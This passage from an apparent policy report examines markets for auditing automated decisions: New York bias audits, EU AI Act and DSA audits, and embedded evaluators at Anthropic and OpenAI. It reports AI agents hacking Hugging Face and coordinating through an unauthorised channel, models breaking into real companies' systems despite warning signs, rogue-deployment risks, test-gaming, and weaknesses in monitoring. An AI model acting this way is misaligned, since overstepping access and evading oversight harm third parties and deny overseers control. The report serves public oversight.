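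Enforcement may now become stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has more money and staff, a division for research and data analysis, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Automated decisions are among his early priorities.

Companies already seem to be buying reviews because they may be inspected, though not all of these reviews produce public reports. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider hiring lawyers to review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the findings confidential. Such a review may well lead an employer to fix a faulty tool, but applicants will probably never see the results.

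### Companies that may assess themselves

The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses of AI than New York's law, but it creates little demand for outside auditors. It classifies systems used for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Before selling or using such a system, its developer must check it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and then declare that it complies, but no outside body takes part in the check.

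Exceptions include some systems for identifying people by their faces or other physical traits, which need an outside assessment if the developer has not fully applied the official standards. Another exception is AI inside products such as medical devices, which goes through the inspections that already exist for those products. Europe's overworked device certifiers therefore assess the AI in medical devices.

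A European version of our lender that built its own credit model could therefore do the assessment itself. If it bought the model, the vendor would do the assessment. But the Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This supports demand for capable people inside the company, which an audit requirement alone would not do.

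Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to hiring and credit from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were not ready. The proposal resembles the postponements for medical devices and the Pentagon's contractors.

### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much stricter with large online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act, then publish the report. Because designation depends on the number of users, a platform cannot avoid the audit by describing its algorithm differently.

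By the end of 2025, 23 of the 25 services subject to the Digital Services Act's audit requirement had published reports for the second year, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The comparison with New York is a little unfair, because a regulator can watch 25 giant services much more easily than all the employers in a city. Still, the difference between 92% under the Act and 5% in New York is probably largely due to who decides whether the law applies.

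The DSA's audit mandate created a new market. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 audits.

These auditors reported faults even though the platforms were paying them. In the second year, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Platforms most often failed to tell people promptly what had been decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision; 43% of opinions on this obligation were negative. Across all individual obligations, auditors gave negative opinions in 6% of cases, down from 11% a year earlier. Some of this improvement may be real, but the figures include new platforms, and KPMG is judging a market in which it sells audits.

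An auditor can fairly easily check whether a platform sent a message on time, but it is harder to judge whether its recommendation system spreads disinformation or encourages addictive use. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had procedures for assessing such risks, without making their own assessment. EY's report on YouTube disclaimed any opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

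Auditors also let platforms define their own obligations. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, specified that EY would not interpret the law, so EY repeated the law's wording and added Meta's definitions where there were any. For example, Facebook defines "without undue delay" as 72 hours when it handles certain complaints. An audit on these terms may show that Facebook follows its own rules, but not whether those rules satisfy the law. Holznagel thinks it is useful, though, that the public can now read the rules. Zornetta (2026), who studied all 19 reports from the first year, also found significant problems in how auditors verified what platforms disclosed.

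The most serious gaps concern obligations that the Commission is already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because, it said, the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen. The industry group that most of the auditors belong to had advised caution in such cases. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and points out that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

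FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first year, gave opinions even on obligations the Commission was investigating, and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on the management of serious risks to society. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second year X hired BDO, a member of the industry group, which withheld its opinion where the Commission was investigating. Of the original 19 platforms, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

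X's change of auditor looks a lot like opinion shopping, although the DSA allows it and nothing published proves why X did it. BDO's report contained no negative opinions on individual obligations, according to KPMG, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. Changing auditors did not stop the Commission from fining X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

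Nearly every company that must buy an audit under the DSA does so, because the Commission decides which companies are covered and can see which have not complied. A regulator could get similar compliance from lenders by making every licensed lender declare how it uses AI and file its audits in a public register. Our lender would then have to buy an audit, but it could still choose a firm that tests little and accepts the lender's own definition of a fair decision.

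## Outside evaluation of frontier AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Banks, employers and online platforms build on these models, so a fault in one of them can harm people who have never heard of the company that trained it.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of frontier AI developers relied on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gave an assessor more access, it did so under an individual contract whose terms were rarely public, and it could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access that is supposed to be close to an employee's.

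### Why a developer would invite evaluators in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work. He made this commitment because he considers such access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) links to similar calls that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella made within days.

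Klein's trust game helps explain why rival developers might agree to outside evaluation. Suppose two developers would both prefer to slow down together, but neither will slow down alone because the other could overtake it. Neither can see inside the other company, so neither believes the other's promise to slow down. An evaluator they both trust could make those promises believable, which gives each developer a reason to want one in its own offices even if no law requires it.

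This motive applies only to what rivals care about. A developer would like to know whether its competitor has really paused a training run, but it gains little from learning that the competitor's chatbot gives bad medical advice.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord does not define independence, so each company has a lot of freedom to decide who qualifies.

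OpenAI promised more than it later put into its contracts with outside assessors. On 12 September its chief executive, Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He is glad that OpenAI signed them when nobody was forcing it to, but he does not think they keep the pledge.

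An Illinois law of July 2026 requires frontier developers to have an audit every year from 2028 and sets rules on auditors' competence and payment. This creates firmer demand for audits, because a company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a pledge on social media. But the EU and the Pentagon both postponed similar requirements when supply or cost became a problem, and Illinois could face the same difficulties before 2028.

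### How much a reader can conclude from an audit

Two audits of the same developer can justify very different amounts of confidence, so Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. This was the highest level anyone achieved in practice in January 2026, and Brundage and his colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

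At the second level, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon, but think the third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

Financial auditing helps show why the fourth level is so difficult. EY could have written to a bank in Singapore to ask whether Wirecard's money was there. But if an AI developer says it has never trained a model in a certain way, the evidence is on the developer's own computers, and an auditor would have to know that it had seen all of them.

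Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They also want audit findings to expire, because a developer may change a model, the software around it or its safeguards, which could make an accurate finding misleading within weeks. Each finding should therefore state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when they change. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would need a similar rule to remain useful between audits.

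### Testing a model before its release

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model may also recognise that someone is testing it, and its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

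In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose in development, long before there was a final version for outsiders to test, as they normally would.

Afterwards, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces part of their account. The investigation took at most 18 person-days, which is very little for a break-in at another company. Their account was still the first from outside the two companies involved, according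 to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### The terms of entry

The arrangements since then have been longer, but they differ a great deal. The table compares four of them.

| Evaluator and company | Staff | Length | Limits on what the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, after the July attack | 3 | 6 days | OpenAI could redact, but METR could say where this affected its conclusions |
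| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact some sensitive information, and METR can say that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and has a say over what employees tell Apollo |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not announced | 6 weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |

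Anthropic gives six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

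Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. In a pilot that starts in December, it will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the reasoning the models write before they answer. They will also see many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes these terms in unusual detail and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

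OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which is outside OpenAI's management, will also receive the unredacted report.

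Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer investigation of whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. For this work, Apollo has agreed not to publish anything an OpenAI employee has said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an employee's careless remark from becoming a finding and makes OpenAI stand behind anything it confirms. But if Apollo can't establish an employee's warning independently, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and how this limited its conclusions.

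Part of the dispute is already public. In December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The same article reports that Nightingale researchers warned that the limited access could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. One will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR would set its own priorities within that run. The other would test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations have only a preliminary agreement on it.

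OpenAI's fourth partner, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of them. By ICAEW's definition, assurance needs an intended reader outside the company, so most of Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Mowshowitz calls it contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its freedom.

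### What evaluators are asking for

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum conditions for embedding evaluators. They want developers to accept that:

- Evaluators control their own reports. No frontier developer owns them or does other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Several evaluators with different expertise work at each company, and can say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
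- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

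OpenAI's agreements satisfy some of these conditions. It chose four organisations with different specialities, and Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment. But OpenAI grants much less access than a senior employee would have. Its ban on publishing results about internal models is also stricter than a redaction process, because it applies even to results that reveal no secret. If Apollo Research is right that serious problems can arise long before release, results about internal models are some of those the public most needs.

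Accenture's role at Anthropic raises a different problem. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose work if it reported that a leading model was unsafe, no matter who paid for the evaluation. Accounting firms faced a similar conflict when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI may well be an advantage, as Anthropic says.

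### Who pays, and with what

Audited companies pay their auditors less often here than in any other audit market discussed so far. METR says it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and space.

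So far, market demand explains little of this evaluation work. Under the market argument, those who need oversight would pay for it, but much of the money comes from foundations and wealthy individuals who want the work done for the public's benefit. This funding avoids the problem of an auditor who is afraid to lose a fee, but it also lets donors influence which risks get attention. METR's donors, for example, support research on whether humans could lose control of AI, so METR is unlikely to check whether a model built into our lender's software rejects sound borrowers from one region.

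Evaluators also depend on developers for things other than fees. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies to run their models. More importantly, it cannot do its work without access to their systems. If METR offended a developer and the developer ended the arrangement, METR would lose no income, but it might lose the project that attracts its donors and its best staff. Access can therefore influence an evaluator much as a fee influences an auditor, and donations cannot replace lost access.

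But METR also has strong reasons not to favor developers. Its donors presumably want honest reports, and its reputation depends on people believing that it does not flatter the companies it evaluates. DeAngelo's argument about reputation fits METR quite well, because METR evaluates several companies and could lose the trust of all its readers by hiding a problem at one of them.

Accenture may become a more ordinary seller of evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least \$1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Several proposals aim to keep a developer's money from influencing the choice of evaluator.

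### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published at least eight reviews of Anthropic's models, reports or internal systems since October 2025. These reviews are the best evidence of whether an evaluator will criticise a company it depends on for access.

In one review, METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published this original review together with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. A good financial auditor also discusses corrections with a company before it publishes its accounts, but METR let the public see its earlier criticism as well.

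The next report led to a more revealing disagreement. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

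METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A year's worth of research takes six months at a factor of 2 and about three days longer at 1.97. The public statement was literally true on this figure, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to the private report could have noticed the difference.

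On the same day in November, METR published its own assessment. Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Readers cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

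Anthropic's reason is believable. A developer that has found a faster way to do research has a strong commercial reason to hide it, and publishing it could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. METR's spring assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had far fewer problems of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. The difference may have more to do with the subject than with any change in Anthropic's attitude, because evidence of how fast a company is improving often also shows how it does so.

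### Why evaluators want to disclose redactions

A company with a right to redact can use it to protect trade secrets or to hide embarrassing findings. Suppose one assessment in five contains an embarrassing finding, and an honest company redacts half of its assessments to protect trade secrets, regardless of the findings. When a reader sees a redaction by this company, the chance that the assessment contains an embarrassing finding is still 20%.

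Suppose a dishonest company redacts every embarrassing assessment, which make up 20% of the total, and half of the rest. It then redacts 60% of all assessments, and a third of these redactions hide something embarrassing. The reader should be more suspicious of this company, but still can't tell what any particular redaction hides. A reader who doesn't know that something was redacted can't make even this rough adjustment. Evaluators therefore insist on being able to say when a company has removed something and how much it mattered.

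OpenAI has agreed with Apollo Research not to ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce. If a training method teaches a model to deceive people, a full explanation of the problem will usually reveal something about the method, so OpenAI could honestly call that explanation confidential.

The redactions at Anthropic also raise the problem of credence goods again. Readers know more about METR's methods than investors usually know about an auditor's, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of the most important evidence.

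### Whether the methods are good enough

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of auditing frontier developers. She explains that an auditor needs clear claims to check, and AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that someone could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model can do well on a test because its training taught it to game that kind of test. She argues that nobody can develop good safety standards if evaluators have to rely on private judgment under these conditions.

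Apollo Research's pilot partly addresses her first point because it begins with four claims that could turn out to be false: that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so while working inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this approach for other developers too.

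Some of these claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. One clear case is enough to show that a model has tried to undermine its safeguards at work. But suppose the evaluators read $n$ randomly chosen records of a model's work and find no attempt. If the true share of records with an attempt is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The evaluators can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

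$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If outside evaluators read 10,000 records and find no attempts, they can rule out a rate above about 0.03%. At a company whose models do 100 million tasks, that still allows up to about 30,000 attempts.

Evaluators can do better by searching for suspicious records than by reading random ones, but only if they have access to the right data. If the company chooses which records they see, they cannot use the calculation to draw conclusions about the rest. An evaluator may then find nothing simply because the company did not let it look in the right place, which makes the complaint about OpenAI narrowing its pilot more serious than an ordinary dispute over scope.

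So far, evaluators have needed little time to find real problems. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, people from METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI for three weeks, with similar results, according to METR. In the earlier model of a company buying hours of review, reviewers find the most problems in the first hours. If one or two people can still find new weaknesses in three weeks, these companies are probably buying far less testing than would be worthwhile for the public.

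METR's spring assessment also warned that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises these findings and the expectation that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two months after METR published the assessment. The attack differed somewhat from the event METR had described, but it makes the warning look reasonable. It also shows that an outside evaluator's warning may not prevent an incident.

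Evaluators can make dangerous mistakes themselves. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had recklessly ignored signs that the systems were real.

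The companies whose systems the models entered had no part in the decision to run the test, so the oversight itself created an externality. A review firm that bears little of the harm from such an accident will spend too little on preventing it, just as our lender spends too little on checking refusals. A careless test can also do more harm as models become more powerful.

### The dispute over METR's independence

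METR's critics accept that it is candid about its connections. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under such rules.

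METR's funding rules do not address this concern, because a person who takes no money from a company may still hesitate to embarrass a friend who works there. Moore and colleagues would expect much of this bias to be unconscious.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator who already strongly believes that AI is dangerous might be too harsh, while one who is friends with Anthropic's staff might be too lenient. The same person could have both biases, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

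METR's record is better than the first of these criticisms suggests. METR said that Anthropic's February report lacked adequate support, that its August report was less informative than it could have been, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence in November. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left out at least the comment on the August report. The record doesn't show what else METR might have said if its staff had no friends at Anthropic.

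Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, and a government agency can act on any serious problems they find. METR can publish a report, but Anthropic can decide what to do about it. Apollo Research acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect important decisions.

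Publicity gives METR some influence, because investors, customers and other developers would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement just after a critical report. It protects METR less against quieter steps, such as answering requests slowly, declining to extend access to a new system, or letting the arrangement lapse during a reorganisation.

Well-qualified evaluators with no connections to the developers would be hard to find. The work requires understanding how frontier models are trained, and most people learn this at a frontier developer or alongside those who work there. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This would improve independence, but the profession is so small that it would also keep some of the most capable evaluators from working where they are needed.

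### A handful of evaluators

Anthropic named three evaluators and OpenAI named four, but METR is on both lists, so the two companies named only six organisations in total. METR also assessed Google and Meta in the spring. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and people from METR and Transluce signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. Ryan Greenblatt investigated the attack on Hugging Face as a member of Redwood Research working under contract for METR, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

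METR's website lists 25 technical staff. The team at Anthropic has six people. If five developers each wanted a permanent team of that size, METR would need 30 people for those teams alone, leaving nobody for its research or for investigating incidents. Gyges criticises METR as too small, and this is hard to dispute. Other organisations can help, but Transluce and Apollo Research are only now starting their first embedded projects at OpenAI.

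A shortage of money seems to be less of an obstacle than a shortage of people. METR raised commitments of about \$71 million in the six months to August 2026. If an evaluator costs \$500,000 a year, including salary and equipment, that would pay for 142 years of work, or nearly six years for each of METR's 25 technical staff. At the same cost, the \$2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest would employ 800 people for five years. Much of it may go to computing or software, but even a quarter of it would pay for many more people than METR has.

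The next few years will therefore be a fair test of the market argument's fourth premise. If the money goes to training new evaluators, supply may grow quickly, and Accenture has an advantage because its specialist AI business, Faculty, already employs people with relevant skills. If the money mostly goes to hiring experienced people away from METR, Apollo Research and the developers' own safety teams, the number of evaluators will barely change. Anthropic could then gain outside evaluators from another developer's safety team, leaving that developer with fewer people to check its own models.

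Security is another reason to worry about relying on so few organisations. An evaluator with access to several developers is an attractive target for anyone who wants those developers' secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models. In the second, attackers probed its public computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If a future attacker reached sensitive material, every developer that works with METR would have a good reason to suspend its access at once.

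Anthropic would then lose a team that has studied its risk reports for more than a year, and OpenAI would lose the evaluator that it wants to examine its largest training run. Each has other partners, but none could replace METR within a few weeks. Unlike our lender, both companies still employ many of the people who know their systems best, so they would not be helpless. The public would be worse off, because it would again have to rely mainly on what the companies say about themselves.

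## Ways to separate auditors from their clients' money

METR can refuse money from AI companies because donors pay for its work. Donors are unlikely to fund audits of every lender, employer and online platform that automates its decisions, so most auditors will have to depend on fees from the companies they examine. Reformers have therefore looked for ways to make a company pay for an audit without letting it choose, reward or punish the auditor.

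The mildest idea is to ban fees that depend on the result. In 2026 Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill under which AI developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The duty to report is valuable, but the rule on fees does little to reduce the conflict of interest, because a client can pay this year's evaluator in full and hire a different one next year. The auditor in the earlier example expected to lose 16 million in future profit by reporting a problem, none of it from contingent fees.

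### Paying auditors from a common fund

In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest when researchers assigned them to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their work. A similar scheme could require every lender that automates its loan decisions to pay a levy into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay each lender's auditor. In the earlier model of a company buying review, 391 hours at 200 an hour cost 78,200. A lender that decides 50,000 applications a year could cover this with a levy of about 1.56 per application.

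Such a fund would help keep auditors honest, because clients that don't choose their auditor can't drop it. It would also raise demand for review, because an administrator could buy 391 hours for every lender, including those that would buy only 230 for themselves.

The fund could also pay for training. The audit firm that stopped training once software took over its trainees' routine work would start again with a grant of 30 per trainee, since it needed only 25 to break even. Competitors could still poach its trainees, but the competitors' clients would have helped pay for the training through the fund.

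However, assignment also removes an incentive for auditors to be honest. In DeAngelo's account, an auditor caught hiding a problem loses its other clients. If all its work comes from the fund, only the administrator can take that work away. Suppose an auditor can save 40,000 by skipping half of its tests, and the administrator repeats one audit in five and always notices when tests are missing. Skipping them pays on average unless the penalty is at least 200,000. Exclusion from the fund might cost a firm that much, but the administrator can exclude firms only if others are available to replace them.

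A lender could also reward a friendly auditor with a consulting contract or a job, so the scheme would need rules against both. Random assignment could also send a specialist in hiring software to examine a loan model. As a compromise, the administrator could offer the lender a choice of three suitable firms. If each firm has a 5% chance of being willing to approve a bad model, the lender has a 14% chance of finding such a firm among three, compared with 64% if it could approach 20.

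Many organisations that assess AI are small and at risk of becoming directly dependent on money from the companies they examine, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press. Paying them from a common fund would make them depend on its administrator instead. A government running the fund could quietly send less work to an auditor whose findings it disliked. Random assignment protects against this better than assignment by expertise, which is a good reason to accept that some auditors will be badly matched to their work.

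### Letting insurers hire the auditor

An insurer that covers a company's losses has its own reason to hire an honest auditor, even if the company might prefer a lenient one. Suppose a lender wants 10 million of cover, and the insurer's auditor finds a fault that raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 5%. The insurer's expected yearly cost rises from 200,000 to 500,000, so if the auditor hid the fault, the insurer would undercharge by 300,000 a year.

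Insurers are also better able than most readers of audit reports to tell good auditors from bad ones. A large insurer can compare hundreds of audits with the claims that followed, while an investor may read one auditor's reports and never learn what the auditor missed. This partly solves the credence-good problem, but only for faults that lead to claims.

The case for having insurers hire auditors, including Lawrence Cunningham's proposal to insure financial statements, is mostly theoretical, apart from old examples such as London's register of merchant ships. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has compared auditors hired by insurers with auditors hired by clients.

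The insurer still has no financial reason to look for wrongful refusals that never lead to a claim. It may also keep the audit private, since it needs the findings only to set the premium. Lenders could be required to publish their premiums. A jump from 200,000 to 500,000 would then warn outsiders without revealing trade secrets, but premiums can also rise because insurers have had a bad year.

Very large losses are harder still, because an accident could cost more than the insurer's entire capital. The insurer is then in the same position as the company with 2 million in assets and a possible liability of 10 million. It gains from each premium but can't pay for the worst outcome. So this arrangement depends heavily on government. Courts or legislators have to settle who is liable, a law has to make companies buy cover, and a regulator has to check that insurers can pay.

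### Two auditors, or a new one every few years

The British competition authority recommended joint audits to help smaller audit firms grow. Joint audits would also help the market survive the collapse of an audit firm, because the second auditor would already know the client.

Joint audits also make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Among the same 20 firms, the client's chance of finding two lenient ones is only 26%. However, the client still pays both firms and can replace them.

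Whether two auditors find more faults than one auditor depends on how they divide the work. If both check everything and each has an independent 60% chance of finding a fault, together they have an 84% chance. If each checks only half the accounts, the chance is 60% again, and the client also pays for extra meetings. Having two firms examine everything costs nearly twice as much as hiring one and requires twice as many reviewers, who may be scarce.

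Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. Suppose the 16 million in future profit consists of 2 million a year for eight years. If the rules force the auditor out after two more years, it has only 4 million to lose by reporting a problem, and staying silent is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 2%, instead of 8%. In its final year, it has no future profit from that client to lose.

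Each time a client rotates auditors, the new one has to learn the client's systems. If this takes 300 hours, it averages 30 hours a year over a ten-year appointment and 100 hours a year over a three-year one. An evaluator inside an AI company probably needs especially long to learn how the company's training and monitoring work, so frequent rotation would waste some of the scarcest labour in this market.

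Rotation also does little about an auditor's need to win its next client. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, and auditors still reported false readings. A plant looking for a new auditor could ask its neighbours which ones had been lenient.

The evidence that consulting fees distort audits is mixed, and a ban on consulting seriously reduces choice for a large bank that has four audit firms to choose from. This may be a smaller problem in AI evaluation, where organisations such as METR have never had a consulting business to give up.

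### What inspection did to American auditors

An administrator must be able to recognise bad auditors to punish them, and American financial auditing offers the best evidence on whether public inspectors can do this. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, the US profession regulated itself for more than 50 years before Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others every three years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so research on these inspections shows what a public overseer adds under that arrangement.

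The PCAOB inspects every US firm that audits listed companies, so researchers have no uninspected American firms for comparison. Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States often use auditors from their home countries. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect those auditors too, but some governments don't let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared the foreign auditors that inspectors could reach with those they couldn't.

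Compared with auditors in countries that shut out foreign inspectors, auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts reliable. Their clients also showed less earnings management. The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, so the difference probably isn't just due to some countries having better auditors. It appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. The comparison can't entirely rule out other differences between the countries that began to matter around the same time.

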